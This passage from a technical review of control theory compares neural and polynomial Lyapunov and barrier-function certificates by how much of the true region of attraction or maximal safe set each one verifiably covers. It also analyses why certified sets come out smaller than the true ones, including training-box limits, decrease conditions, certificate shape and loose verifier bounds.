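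Liu and colleagues chose this size because a larger network could fit W more closely but would be hard for dReal to verify. They found that two layers of up to 30 neurons, or three layers of up to 10, gave a good balance between fit and ease of verification.

### Thresholds and coverage

The verified threshold is 0.640 for the stiff oscillator, 0.742 for the power system and 0.898 for the other oscillator. These thresholds do not rank the certificates by coverage, because the stiff oscillator's certificate covers a larger share of its region of attraction than the power system's does.

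The scalar system ẋ = −x + x³, whose region of attraction is the interval from −1 to 1, shows why. For any α the exact solution is W = 1 − (1 − x²)^(α/2), and the set where W ≤ 0.64 covers

- 93% of the interval if α = 1;
- 80% if α = 2;
- 63% if α = 4.

The same threshold can give very different coverage depending on α, which the designer chooses. A small α gives more coverage at a given threshold because W then rises mostly near the boundary. But for α below 2, W isn't Lipschitz there, and such a steep edge would be hard to approximate with a small smooth network.

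The training box can also limit the threshold, since the certified set must not touch the box's edge. The power system's region of attraction extends beyond its box, so W is below 1 on part of the edge, and the threshold has to stay below the network's smallest value on the edge. Even a perfect network would therefore certify only part of the region. The 82.52% also depends on how much of the region outside the box the reference includes.

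### How the proof works

Verification starts near the equilibrium, where numerical solvers usually fail. Like Fici and colleagues, Liu and colleagues begin with a quadratic function V_P = xᵀPx and split the dynamics into a linear part Ax and a remainder g(x). P solves PA + AᵀP = −Q, with Q usually the identity matrix, and V_P decreases wherever

2xᵀPg(x) ≤ r|x|²,

where r is slightly below the smallest eigenvalue of Q. Both sides vanish at the equilibrium. dReal computes with intervals and allows for rounding, so close to the equilibrium it can't tell the two sides apart and reports a false counterexample.

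The mean value theorem gives a sufficient condition that is easier to check: 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ r throughout the ellipsoid V_P ≤ c, where Dg is the matrix of derivatives of g. At the equilibrium the left side is 0 while r stays close to 1, and this margin lets the solver decide the inequality there. The result covers the equilibrium itself, unlike Ledesma Martin and Pauli's proof, which leaves out a small neighborhood of it.

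The LyZNet program then enlarges the certified set in two steps. First it looks for a larger ellipsoid from which every trajectory reaches the first one. Then it uses the neural function W_N and looks for two thresholds c₁ < c₂ with these properties:

1. W_N falls at least at some fixed rate wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂.
2. The set W_N ≤ c₁ lies inside the certified ellipsoid.
3. The set W_N ≤ c₂ doesn't touch the edge of the box.

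A trajectory that starts where W_N ≤ c₂ therefore moves to lower values of W_N until it reaches the ellipsoid, and from there it converges. The program finds the largest c₂ by bisection, making new solver calls for each trial value. The whole process took about 56 minutes for the power system and 16 minutes for the oscillator with μ = 1.

### Training for volume directly

*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (Bechihi and Kapnopoulos, 2025) directly rewards a larger region-of-attraction estimate during training. Its Lyapunov function is a quadratic term plus the square of a small network's output, shifted to be zero at the equilibrium. The function is positive everywhere else by construction, so the decrease condition is the only Lyapunov condition left to train for.

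The training loss uses a grid over the state space. A grid point counts only if V decreases there and at every other grid point where V is no larger. Suppose five grid points have V equal to 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and V fails to decrease at the third. Only the first two count, even if V decreases at the fourth and fifth. The loss is minus this count, with smooth functions in place of the yes-or-no tests so that gradient descent can work. A violation close to the equilibrium lowers the count far more than one near the edge, just as it shrinks the final certified region more.

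dReal then checks the conditions between the grid points. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos say the method is significantly less conservative than traditional Lyapunov methods. This compares certificates with each other, so it doesn't by itself show how much of the true region they cover.

### Why polynomials do badly on the power system

The two-machine system describes two connected generators. Its states are an angle x₁ and the rate x₂ at which the angle changes:

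ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = −0.5x₂ − (sin(x₁ + π/3) − sin(π/3)).

Sum-of-squares programming can't handle the sine directly, so Liu and colleagues replaced the model with a Taylor expansion, a polynomial that matches it near the equilibrium. A three-term expansion of the expression in brackets, 0.5x₁ − 0.433x₁² − 0.083x₁³, illustrates the error. The real system has an unstable equilibrium at x₁ = π/3, about 1.05, where the expression is zero, but the polynomial is zero at 0.97. At x₁ = −3, the polynomial's value is 75% too large in magnitude. More terms would reduce these errors, but without a bound on the remaining error, a sum-of-squares proof applies only to the polynomial, not to the power system.

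The shape of the region probably matters too. The unstable equilibrium on the right is only 1.05 away, while the next one on the left is at −5.24, so the region is lopsided. The standard sum-of-squares algorithm enlarges the certified set by fitting larger and larger copies of a "shape function" inside it. Researchers usually choose a norm or a quadratic function, both of which are symmetric about the equilibrium, so the shape reaches the boundary on the right while much of the left is still uncovered. Liu and colleagues note that there is no known principled way to choose better shapes.

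They report that raising the polynomial's degree did not seem to help, which suggests that degree isn't the main limit. They also tried a rational Lyapunov function that Vannelli and Vidyasagar published in 1985, but its region was smaller than the sum-of-squares one, and dReal couldn't verify it.

The sum-of-squares method has convex optimization problems, so a solver can reliably find their best solutions. Training a network isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, and another run may give a somewhat different set. Liu and colleagues accept this in exchange for a more flexible function, which covers more than four times the area on the power system.

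### Systems on which the ratio fails

Researchers often compare certified regions on an inverted pendulum with a linear controller and no torque limit:

ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = sin x₁ − x₂ − (4.4142x₁ + 2.3163x₂).

Liu and colleagues proved in under a millisecond that this pendulum converges from every state. The test can be done by hand. The only nonlinear term is sin x₁ − x₁, whose derivative lies between −2 and 0. Solving for P gives 2‖P·Dg(x)‖ ≤ 0.98 everywhere, which is below the test's limit of 0.9999. The region of attraction is therefore the whole plane, so comparing certified areas on this pendulum can only show which method certifies more of a chosen box.

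A ten-state system in the same two papers also converges from every state. The LyZNet program verified it in three ways inside the box [−1, 1]¹⁰, and each time it found the largest set that the chosen shape allows:

| How the program treats the ten states | Shape of the certified set | Share of the box |
|---|---|---|
| all together | a ball | 0.25% |
| in five pairs | a product of five discs | 30% |
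| one at a time | a cube | 100% |

Each of the three proofs certifies the largest set its shape allows, but the shares of the region of attraction they cover differ by a factor of 400. These shares depend only on geometry, because the ball and the discs just touch the walls of the box.

In the larger box [−10, 10]¹⁰, dReal didn't finish checking the ball within 12 hours. With the states treated one at a time, the program certified the cube [−5, 5]¹⁰ in 23 seconds. No larger cube centered on the equilibrium is invariant. On the face x₁ = −c, the linear decay pushes x₁ inwards at rate c, while the neighboring state can push it outwards at up to 0.5c and a quadratic coupling at up to 0.1c². The inward push can always match these only if c is at most 5. The certified cube fills 0.1% of the box, although every state in the box converges.

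Liu and colleagues also verified a neural function for the ten-state system, but they had to keep the network small, and the neural function's certified region was smaller than the quadratic function's. For their 20-state chain of ten oscillators, they plot the certified sets of only two oscillators. For those two, the neural sets are larger than the sum-of-squares ones. Even if each of ten certified sets covered 95% of its own oscillator's region, their product would cover only about 60% of the product of those regions.

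### Certified sets that avoid obstacles

Serry and colleagues work with states that both converge and stay within the constraints on the way, the overlap of the region of attraction and the true safe region. They work in discrete time and weight each state by a function γ that is at least 1 inside the constraints, rises to infinity at their edge, and is infinite outside. Up to a constant factor, they define

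V(x) = γ(x₀)|x₀|² + γ(x₁)|x₁|² + γ(x₂)|x₂|² + …

along the trajectory x₀ = x, x₁, x₂ and so on. A single step outside the constraints makes the sum infinite, and so does a trajectory that fails to converge. With W = 1 − exp(−V), the set they want is exactly where W < 1. They prove that W is the only bounded solution of a Zubov-type equation that is continuous and zero at the equilibrium. An earlier equation of this kind contained a minimum, which makes gradient-based training harder, and theirs doesn't.

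One test puts a circular obstacle of radius 0.25 at the point (1, 1) in the oscillator's state space. From the published matrix and threshold, the quadratic certificate is an ellipse that has an area of about 2.8, or 8% of the training box, and just touches the obstacle. The verified threshold is 11.14, whereas the box alone would have allowed 85.43. On the two-machine system with two small obstacles, the ellipse fills about 5% of the box and again touches an obstacle. A better verifier could not enlarge either ellipse, because any larger copy would overlap an obstacle.

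A neural function's level sets can curve around an obstacle, and in both tests the neural set is visibly larger than the ellipse. Neither plot shows what fraction of the true set the neural set covers.

The choice of verifier affects which plants can be tested. dReal took 402 seconds to verify the neural function for the oscillator, and α,β-CROWN took 358. For the two-machine system, dReal took 3,491 seconds on a CPU and α,β-CROWN took 295 seconds on a GPU. For a four-state power system without obstacles, dReal produced no result in seven days, while α,β-CROWN completed the proof.

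### Loops with a neural controller

A neural controller makes the proof harder because the proof must also account for the controller's output at every state. Detailleur and colleagues contrast two ways of describing the controller in a proof.

Yin, Seiler and Arcak used quadratic constraints in a 2022 paper to describe neurons by inequalities that other functions also satisfy. For example, a ReLU neuron outputs y = max(0, v) for an input v, which satisfies y(y − v) ≤ 0. At v = 1, this constraint allows every y from 0 to 1, although the neuron's output is exactly 1. A certificate based on such constraints holds for every network that satisfies them, so the certified set must lie in the region of attraction of every one of those networks. It may therefore be much smaller than the actual controller's region of attraction.

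The sum-of-squares method that Newton and Papachristodoulou published in the same year can describe the neuron exactly with three polynomial conditions:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ v,  y(y − v) = 0.

At v = 1 these allow only y = 1, and at v = −1 only y = 0. The certificate can still be conservative, because the solver searches only among polynomials of limited degree.

Detailleur and colleagues applied this method to a two-wheeled balancing robot similar to the one that Fici and colleagues simulated. Its motors accept at most 2 volts, so no controller can stabilize it from every state. The neural controller has 36 neurons in its three main layers, plus two that enforce the voltage limit. It imitates a model predictive controller that is too slow to run on the robot's onboard computer.

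The researchers first looked for a function V that decreases at every state of a chosen ellipsoid. V is built from the state, the neurons' outputs and the controller's output, so it can change form where neurons switch on or off. They then looked for the largest sublevel set of V inside that ellipsoid. They enlarged the ellipsoid until the first step had no solution.

One study plots the certified set next to the feasible set of the imitated controller, which contains the states from which that controller's optimization problem has a solution. The certified set is smaller, but the study considers it large enough to be useful. In experiments that started the robot inside the certified set, the neural controller kept the robot's position more accurately than a linear controller did. However, the proof applies only to a linearized model of the robot.

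The feasible set isn't a proper reference for a coverage ratio, because the network only approximates the slower controller and may fail from some states inside the set and succeed from others outside it. The ellipsoid's shape comes from the loop's behavior near the equilibrium, and in the plane of the robot's speed and pitch rate it already reaches the edge of the feasible set. Detailleur and colleagues suggest that enlarging it further would probably require a different shape.

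The missing ratio could be estimated by simulation on an ordinary laptop. Running 10,000 starting states for 20 seconds each, at the robot's 100 control steps per second, takes 20 million evaluations of a 38-neuron network. The estimate, like the proof, would apply to the linearized model. A second set of runs on the nonlinear equations could show how much the linearization matters.

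## How much of the largest safe set do certificates cover?

When a system must stay within its constraints but need not converge, researchers usually compare certified sets with the maximal control-invariant set, computed on a Hamilton–Jacobi grid. Published ratios for safety certificates range from 40% to 98%, but most use a different reference, and the 98% applies to one slice of one plant.

### How a function marks out a safe set

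A mass on a line has a maximal safe set that is simple to calculate. Its position p must stay between −1 and 1, and a motor can change its velocity v by at most 1 unit per second. A mass moving right needs a distance of v²/2 to stop under full braking, so a controller can keep it safe exactly when v²/2 ≤ 1 − p. The mirror-image condition applies to a mass moving left. The two conditions enclose the maximal set, which has an area of 16/3, or about 5.33, in the plane of position and velocity.

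A control barrier function h describes such a set by its sign. It is zero or positive on the set and negative outside. Wang (2023), in *Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis from TU Delft, uses the standard condition that at every allowed state some admissible input u must satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −γh(x),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a positive constant. At the edge of the set h is zero, so some input must keep it from falling. Inside the set h may fall, but no faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero. For the mass moving right, h = 1 − p − v²/2 satisfies the condition inside the set, because full braking keeps this h constant.

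Invariance needs the condition only at the edge. Wang requires it at every allowed state, including those outside the set, where h must rise.

Wang's barrier function certifies a control-invariant set because its condition refers to the best available input, so it is fair to compare that set with the maximal control-invariant set. The neural value functions of Yang, Hu and colleagues instead certify part of the safe region of one particular policy.

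### A neural barrier function for a pendulum

Wang trains a network with one hidden layer of 36 neurons to approximate a barrier function with the largest possible safe set. If ρ(x) is the distance from x to the edge of the allowed states, negative outside them, the ideal function satisfies

min{ρ(x) − h(x), max over u of ḣ(x, u) + γh(x)} = 0.

This keeps h no greater than the distance to the nearest violation and enforces the barrier condition. At every state, one of these two constraints must hold with equality, so h can't be smaller than necessary.

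The verifier uses branch and bound. On each rectangle of states, it bounds the network, its gradient and the pendulum's motion separately, then checks the barrier condition for the worst combination of those bounds. It splits rectangles that fail, and if one still fails at the minimum size, its center becomes a new training point. Training and verification together took 1,214 seconds.

Wang plots the certified set beside a set computed on a Hamilton–Jacobi grid. The certified set is slightly smaller than the grid's and larger than the set from an earlier neural method that starts from a guessed safe region. The thesis doesn't report the areas, so the comparison is only visual.

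The pendulum is also an easy test, because the network only has to learn a rectangle with two corners rounded off. The rod may swing up to 150 degrees either way at up to 4 rad/s. Its motor can accelerate it at 36 rad/s², compared with at most 14.7 rad/s² from gravity. By the thesis's equation, a rod at top speed can stop within about 17 degrees, so the maximal set fills about 98% of the allowed rectangle of angles and speeds.

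The grid set is also an imperfect reference. Wang tested the barrier condition at a million points. The verified network satisfied it at all of them, while the grid's function failed at 1.9% with a grid spacing of 0.2 and at 0.0064% with the spacing of 0.05 used for the picture.

To make verification easier, Wang adds a small margin to the condition during training, which shrinks the certified set. Among networks of the same depth, those with more neurons per layer produced larger sets.

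A small safe set can also reduce performance. In another experiment, a simulated robot with four states learned to drive around an obstacle while a neural barrier function corrected its unsafe actions. The robot did not collide in any training run, but its reward settled at a lower level than without the correction. Wang attributes the lower reward to the safe set being smaller than it could be, which restricted exploration.

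### Nine value functions with a ratio

For each of nine tasks, Yang, Hu and colleagues report the share of the policy's safe region that lies in the verified set. They estimate the safe region from 100-step runs started at random states.

| Task | States | Policy | Share of the policy's safe region | Extent in each direction, if the shapes match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | linear | 94.0% | 97% |
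| Pendulum | 2 | linear | 96.2% | 98% |
| Unicycle | 3 | linear | 91.1% | 97% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | linear | 75.0% | 93% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | linear | 90.6% | 98% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | linear | 40.4% | 80% |
| Point mass | 4 | linear | 59.4% | 88% |
| Robot dog | 5 | neural | 87.2% | 97% |
| Robot arm | 6 | linear | 40.3% | 86% |

The last column again gives the n-th root of the ratio, to account for the number of states. The cart-pole and the robot arm have almost the same ratio, but the cart-pole's certificate is more conservative by this measure. Dimension alone doesn't explain the low figures, since the four-state tasks range from 40% to 91%.

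Eight of the nine policies are linear feedback laws with input limits, so their ratios are only a rough reference for neural controllers. The ninth, for the robot dog, is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The robot's five states are its speed and the positions of a goal and an obstacle. As with the other nonlinear plants, the proof applies to a separate network fitted to the dynamics, so the 87% depends on how well that network matches the robot.

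The robot dog's designers had trained their own value network and used it as a safety filter without verifying it. Yang, Hu and colleagues found a starting state that this network classified as safe, although the trajectory from it hit the obstacle. Their verified network classified the same state as unsafe.

The reported ratios may be slightly too low because the runs stop after 100 steps. None of them measures how much of the maximal control-invariant set the policies reach.

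### A set defined by a backup policy

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) certifies only a small base set around an equilibrium, where a linear controller keeps the system forever, instead of fitting a function to the whole safe set. From other states, a neural backup policy steers the system toward the base set. The backup-induced set contains every state from which the policy reaches the base set within T seconds without breaking a constraint.

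This set is invariant by construction. From any state in it, the backup leads to the base set, where the linear controller takes over. Every state along the way also belongs to the set, because the base set can be reached from there in less time. The proof therefore involves only the base set and this argument, not the quality of the neural backup. A badly trained backup would reach the base set from fewer states, so the full set would be smaller but still invariant.

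The set has no explicit formula. At every control step, a computer simulates the backup from the current state, then picks the admissible input closest to the one a separate task policy proposes, subject to constraints that keep a safe backup available.

The guarantee applies to this combination, not to the task policy alone. When Yun and colleagues removed the correction from a trained quadrotor policy, it exceeded its ceiling in all 1,000 test flights. The theorem also assumes an exact model of the plant. In practice, the program checks the constraints at a finite number of times along the backup trajectory, which is enough only if further conditions on smoothness and control rate hold.

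The comparison with a Hamilton–Jacobi set uses a vehicle that must stay within 1.8 meters of its lane's center and keep its heading within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. Its three states are lateral position, speed and heading. At a speed of 5 m/s, on a grid of 256 lateral positions and 241 headings, the backup-induced set contained 98.18% of the points that the Hamilton–Jacobi computation classed as safe.

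That figure comes from only one slice of a three-dimensional set, at the speed on which the base set is centered. For this study, Yun and colleagues trained a new backup policy and gave it 3 seconds to reach the base set, whereas their driving experiments allowed 1 second. They report no such ratio for the 1-second horizon. The Hamilton–Jacobi set is also a numerical approximation.

The horizon matters most at other speeds. A vehicle going straight down the middle of the lane at 12 m/s is safe, since speed has no limit in this task. But it can brake at only 5 m/s², so after 1 second it is still going 7 m/s. It belongs to the one-second set only if the base set extends to 7 m/s. A longer horizon includes more such states but takes more computation. The one-second version solves a problem with 89 inequalities at every control step, and a three-second version with the same spacing would need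 249.

With the one-second horizon, the learned backup recovered from 33% of the states in a chosen region, compared with 23% for a hand-designed backup. The region may include states that no controller could save, so these percentages don't measure coverage of the largest safe set. On a winding path designed to leave the lane, the learned backup's larger set reduced the average lateral error from 0.97 to 0.53 meters, and the vehicle stayed in the lane with both backups.

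Yun and colleagues also tested a quadrotor with ten states, far too many for a grid. For this system, they report only that the learned backup recovered from 84% of the starting states relevant to the maneuver, compared with 60% for a hand-designed backup.

### What an overestimated unsafe set costs

Some tools instead compute a backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the system enters a forbidden region within a given time. Such a tool is sound if its tube contains every unsafe state. Any safe states that the tube includes by mistake are left out of the safe set, which makes that set too small.

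*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares two ways to compute the tube for the same neural controller. The controller has two hidden layers of 128 neurons and imitates a model predictive controller. The rover it controls drives at 1 m/s towards a goal, with a round obstacle of radius 1 m in the way. The controller receives the rover's position with errors of up to 0.5 m along each axis and its heading with errors of up to 0.1 rad.

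The paper's own method, RoVer-CoRe, bounds the network's output at each point of a 100 × 100 × 100 grid, then solves the Hamilton–Jacobi equation with the worst output within those bounds. NNV 2.0, the tool it is compared with, propagates geometric shapes backwards in time from the obstacle and encloses them in boxes after each step.

| Horizon | Grid-based tube (m²·rad) | Set-based tube (m²·rad) | Ratio of the tubes | Set-based safe volume, as a share of the grid-based one |
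|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 | 98% |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 | 95% |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 | 91% |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 | 85% |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 | 78% |

The last column gives the volume left after subtracting each tube from the state box (about 1,257 m²·rad), assuming that both tubes lie inside it. Lin and colleagues also tried a tighter setting of NNV 2.0 that skips the boxes. Its tube was still 2.04 times the size of the grid-based one after 1 second, and the computation became intractable beyond that.

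A tube twice as large reduced the safe volume by only about 3% in that case, because the obstacle is small compared with the box. In a narrow corridor, the same error could leave no safe states. The ratio of tube sizes also depends on the obstacle, which takes up 19.7 m²·rad of every tube. Excluding the obstacle, the tightest set-based tube is about three times the size of the grid-based one.

These results cover a finite horizon and don't establish an invariant set. A rover heading straight for the obstacle from 5 meters away is outside the 2.5-second tube, even if its controller will later drive it into the obstacle. The grid-based tube is also not exact, because it relies on bounds on the network's output that can be loose.

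Simulation would have been a poor reference here. In a related experiment with several obstacles, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 trajectories with random perception errors from every grid state, but the simulations missed many unsafe states that the worst-case computation found. If the guarantee has to hold for the worst possible error, a safe region measured with random errors is too large, which makes certificates look more conservative than they are.

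### When the policy is the limit

The slanted boxes that Harapanahalli and colleagues use are a simple kind of invariant polytope, a set with flat faces.

For the mass on a line, one such box has two sides at p = −1 and p = 1 and two slanted sides, v = 0.707(1 − p) and v = −0.707(1 + p). To stay inside the upper slanted side, the mass must brake at 0.707v. This reaches the motor's limit at the top corner, so no steeper pair of sides would work. The box has an area of 2.83, or 53% of the maximal control-invariant set.

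If a policy always brakes at 0.707v, the mass travels a further 1.41v before it stops, so the policy's true safe region is exactly the slanted box. The proof covers all of that region, so the missing 47% of the largest safe set is due entirely to the policy.

Now suppose the policy brakes at full force whenever the mass moves. Its true safe region is then the whole maximal set. The slanted box is still invariant, but a proof that uses it covers only 53% of that region.

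Both certificates score 53% against the maximal set, but only the second policy would gain from a more flexible one.

Published comparisons mix the two causes to different degrees. Yang, Hu and colleagues compare their certified sets with the policy's own safe region, so their low ratios are due to the certificate. The backup-induced set of Yun and colleagues includes every state from which the backup policy reaches the base set within the horizon, so the 1.82% it misses is due to the backup policy, the length of the horizon and the size of the base set.

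In a rover experiment with several obstacles, the neural controller's tubes were larger than those of the model predictive controller it imitates. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference partly to imitation error, which makes the policy worse, and partly to loose bounds on the network's output, which weaken the proof, but they don't measure the two separately. Evaluating the network at many perturbed states would give tighter estimates of its output range, though without a guarantee. Tubes computed from those estimates would show roughly how much of the difference comes from the policy.

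## What makes a certified set smaller than the true one?

For a fixed policy, four things can make the certified set smaller than the true region:

- The training box ends before the true region does.
- The proof demands that V decrease at states where the invariance argument doesn't need it.
- The level sets of the certificate can't follow the region's boundary.
- The verifier's bounds are too loose to prove a condition that in fact holds.

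Most papers change the policy, the certificate and the verifier together, which hides how much each contributes to the gap. A few experiments keep the trained networks fixed and change one other thing, which gives the clearest evidence.

### The training box

If a sublevel set has to fit inside the training box, it leaves out any safe states beyond the box, however good the policy is. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) proved the decrease condition for an early neural pendulum controller at angles within half a turn of upright and speeds up to 5 rad/s, then took the largest sublevel set inside that box. In simulation, trajectories from outside the certified set also converged, including some that started outside the box.

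Ledesma Martin and Pauli measured how much the choice of box can shrink the certified set. They trained and verified their pendulum networks on a box of ±12 in both angle (rad) and speed (rad/s). Then they froze both networks and ran the verifier on the ring of states just outside the box. If the ring passed, they added it to the box and tried the next one, up to a limit of ±30. Finally, they recomputed the threshold for the enlarged box. The extra proofs took about two minutes per run.

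Expanding the certified sets raised their mean area over five runs from 132 to 821 for PLNet, a neural certificate described below, and from 60 to 324 for a quadratic certificate. The expanded sets are also certified, so they lie inside the true regions. The initial sets therefore covered at most about 16% of the true region with PLNet and 19% with the quadratic certificate.

The true shares are probably lower, because most runs stopped at the ±30 limit rather than at a failed check. If the boxes grew in whole units, the published means and standard deviations fit only one pattern, in which four of the five runs with each certificate reached ±30 and the fifth stopped at ±21 (PLNet) or ±16 (quadratic). In the four quadratic runs that reached ±30, the certified area grew by a factor of 6.25, which is exactly (30/12)². The certified set was the largest copy of one fixed ellipse that fits in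 the box, so its area depends on the box and doesn't show where the policy starts to fail.

The true region could be unbounded. The model doesn't treat a full turn of the rod as a return to the same state, so an angle of 12 rad leaves the policy almost two turns to unwind. With a motor eight times as strong as gravity, the policy may be able to unwind the rod from any angle. If so, the certified set's size would be meaningful only as a share of a stated box.

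For the path-tracking vehicle, a failed check ended every expansion before it reached the limit of ±9. From a training box of ±3, runs with the quadratic certificate stopped between ±5 and ±7, and those with PLNet at about ±4. The mean certified area rose from 12.1 to 55.8 for the quadratic and from 13.6 to 24.2 for PLNet, so the initial sets covered at most 22% and 56% of the true region. The verifier computes only an upper bound on the change in V, so a failed check can mean either that V increases somewhere in the ring or that the bound is loose.

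Differences between the certified sets of different methods often partly reflect the size of the region each method checked. Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, reported certified regions several times larger than earlier methods had found on the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle. According to Yang, Dai and colleagues, the pendulum box in that paper had an area of 576, whereas two earlier neural methods had checked only discs of radius 6 and 4, with areas of 113 and 50. Neither earlier method could have certified a region larger than its disc, even if its policy was safe over a larger one.

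### Decrease where the proof doesn't need it

The older kind of proof requires the decrease condition to hold over the whole training box, although only states in the certified set get a guarantee. In the PLNet runs on the pendulum, the first certified set filled 23% of the box, but the condition also had to hold on the other 77%.

Yang, Dai and colleagues instead require V to decrease and the next state to lie inside the box only for states where V is below ρ, the threshold of the certified set. For the other states, the verifier has to bound only V, which is much easier than bounding a whole step of the closed loop. The program uses bisection to find the largest ρ that passes verification.

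They train the networks on the same condition. If F(x) = V(x⁺) − (1 − κ)V(x), where κ is the fraction by which V must shrink at each step, and H(x⁺) measures how far the next state lies outside the box, the violation at x is

min{ max(0, F(x)) + c₀H(x⁺), ρ − V(x) },

where c₀ is a positive weight. It is positive only where V is below the threshold and the next step breaks one of the requirements. Training therefore doesn't spend effort on states that the certified set will leave out. They also set ρ above the smallest value of V on the box's edge, which lets the sublevel set grow past the box until the box cuts it off.

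The planar quadrotor's training box allows positions up to 0.75 m from the target, tilts up to 90 degrees, speeds up to 4 m/s and rotation up to 3 rad/s. When Yang, Dai and colleagues required V to decrease over the whole box, a gradient attack kept finding violations throughout training, so they had no candidate worth verifying. The six-dimensional box has 64 corners, each combining extreme positions, tilt and speeds, and the proof fails if there is a single corner from which V doesn't decrease. The attack also kept finding violations for an eight-state version in which the quadrotor senses its height by lidar. With the new condition, the attack soon stopped finding violations during training, and the verifier completed both proofs.

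A second experiment isolates the effect of the condition. Yang, Dai and colleagues trained pendulum and path-tracking networks with the code of Wu and colleagues, then verified the same networks under both conditions. The newer condition certified a larger set on both plants. The older set touches the edge of the box at a single point, while the newer one runs along the edge. The paper plots the sets but doesn't give their areas.

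In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's expansion, every ring still has to pass the check in full, including its corners, as under the older condition. On the path-tracking vehicle, the quadratic certificate's set fills only a third of the box the verifier checked, so the violation that stopped the expansion may well have been far from the set. Checking only the part of each ring where the certificate is below a trial threshold would probably have let the set grow further.

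Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, narrow the condition further. They work in continuous time and, like Liu and colleagues, choose two thresholds, c₁ < c₂. The verifier has to show that

- V falls wherever it lies between c₁ and c₂ inside the box;
- the motion points inwards at the edge of the box, wherever V ≤ c₂.

Both sublevel sets are then invariant, and every trajectory from the larger one reaches the smaller one in finite time. The proof doesn't show convergence inside the smaller set, but in example runs that set took up at most 0.08% of the region on six two-state plants and 0.003% on the cart-pole.

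If only invariance is needed, the band between the thresholds can be arbitrarily thin. On the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues proved only that V decreases along trajectories while its value is between 0.2 and 0.20001. A trajectory that starts where V ≤ 0.2 can't cross that band, so it never leaves the certified set, though it may not converge.

### The shape of the certificate

The largest set a certificate can prove invariant depends on the shapes its level sets can take. Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six certificate designs, all with the same policy network architecture. The neural certificates had between 321 and 342 parameters. The table gives the mean certified areas over five runs, before and after expansion.

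| Certificate | Possible sublevel sets | Pendulum, first | Pendulum, expanded | Path tracking, first | Path tracking, expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLNet | a deformed ball with limited stretching | 132 | 821 | 13.6 | 24.2 |
| Quadratic | copies of one ellipse | 60 | 324 | 12.1 | 55.8 |
| Convex network plus absolute values | convex | 50 | 256 | 8.7 | 13.0 |
| Convex network plus squares | convex | 34 | 212 | 9.3 | 16.2 |
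| Plain network | any | 40 | 194 | 9.8 | 16.0 |
| Plain network, made positive | any | 25 | 112 | 7.4 | 8.6 |

A convex network's output is a convex function of the state, so all its sublevel sets are convex. Designs that add a term such as a small multiple of the sum of absolute values of the state are positive away from the equilibrium by construction. For the plain network, the verifier also has to prove positivity. The average for the convex network with squares counts one failed pendulum run as zero.

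PLNet is short for Polyak-Łojasiewicz network. It has the form

V(x) = ½ |G(x) − G(0)|²,

where G is a network that never shrinks a distance by more than a factor μ or stretches it by more than a factor ν. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use μ = 0.5 and ν = 2. V therefore lies between 0.125|x|² and 2|x|², and the farthest point on the boundary of a sublevel set is at most four times as far from the equilibrium as the nearest one. A set that reaches the wall of the ±12 box must contain at least a disc of radius 3. Tighter limits on stretching enlarged the certified sets further.

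The quadratic certificate is small because its ellipse reaches the wall of the box in one direction while it is still narrow in the other. An ellipse of area 60 that touches the wall at 12 extends only about 1.6 units on either side of the equilibrium along its other axis. The largest ellipse that fits in the box is a disc of area 452.

The plain networks can take any shape, including a close approximation of every ellipse, yet their certified areas were smaller on average than the quadratic's on both plants. This is probably because the training loss penalizes violations of the Lyapunov conditions but doesn't reward a large set, so a flexible network can satisfy it with a badly shaped V. PLNet allows only well-rounded shapes, and its first sets were the largest on both plants.

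After expansion, the quadratic certificate overtook PLNet on the path-tracking vehicle, with a certified set 2.3 times as large. Ledesma Martin and Pauli suggest that on this system the quadratic certificate generalizes better to states outside the training region. This is plausible, because a quadratic function has the same shape at every scale, while training constrains a neural V only near the sampled states. PLNet still led the other networks after expansion.

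The policy trains together with the certificate in most of these runs, so the policies also differ slightly between rows. Training six certificates for one fixed policy would separate the effect of the certificate from that of the policy.

In *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024) use a design that allows some non-convex sets but not every shape. They build V from increasing, piecewise-linear functions of one variable, each applied along its own direction in the state space. V then rises along every straight line away from the equilibrium, so its sublevel sets are star-convex, meaning that each contains the whole line segment from the equilibrium to any of its points. Such a set can have dents, but it can't match the shape of a region whose arms curl around the equilibrium.

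This structure also lets them enlarge the set during training. Mixed-integer programming finds the largest square that fits inside the current sublevel set, and gradient descent on the network's parameters enlarges that square. They then retrain the networks until V decreases everywhere on the larger set. On plants with two to four states, they report larger regions than the method of Dai and colleagues, with half the training time. They train over a sublevel set instead of a fixed box, so the gain doesn't come from the shape alone.

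Researchers sometimes choose a less flexible certificate. Yang, Dai and colleagues use neural certificates for the pendulum and the path-tracking vehicle but a quadratic one for the quadrotor, noting that quadratic functions are often easier to train and interpret.

### Loose bounds

A one-dimensional example shows how a sound verifier can fail to prove a true condition. Let x⁺ = 0.9x and V = x², so that V falls by 19% in each step from every state. Suppose the verifier bounds V(x⁺) and V(x) separately on a cell that runs from a to a + w. The largest next value is 0.81(a + w)² and the smallest present value is a², so the check succeeds only if

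0.9(a + w) < a, which means w < a/9.

The check fails on a wider cell even though the condition holds everywhere, because it bounds the two values separately, as if they could come from different x. Splitting the cell fixes this, but the cells have to shrink in proportion to their distance from the equilibrium, so no finite number of them reaches it.

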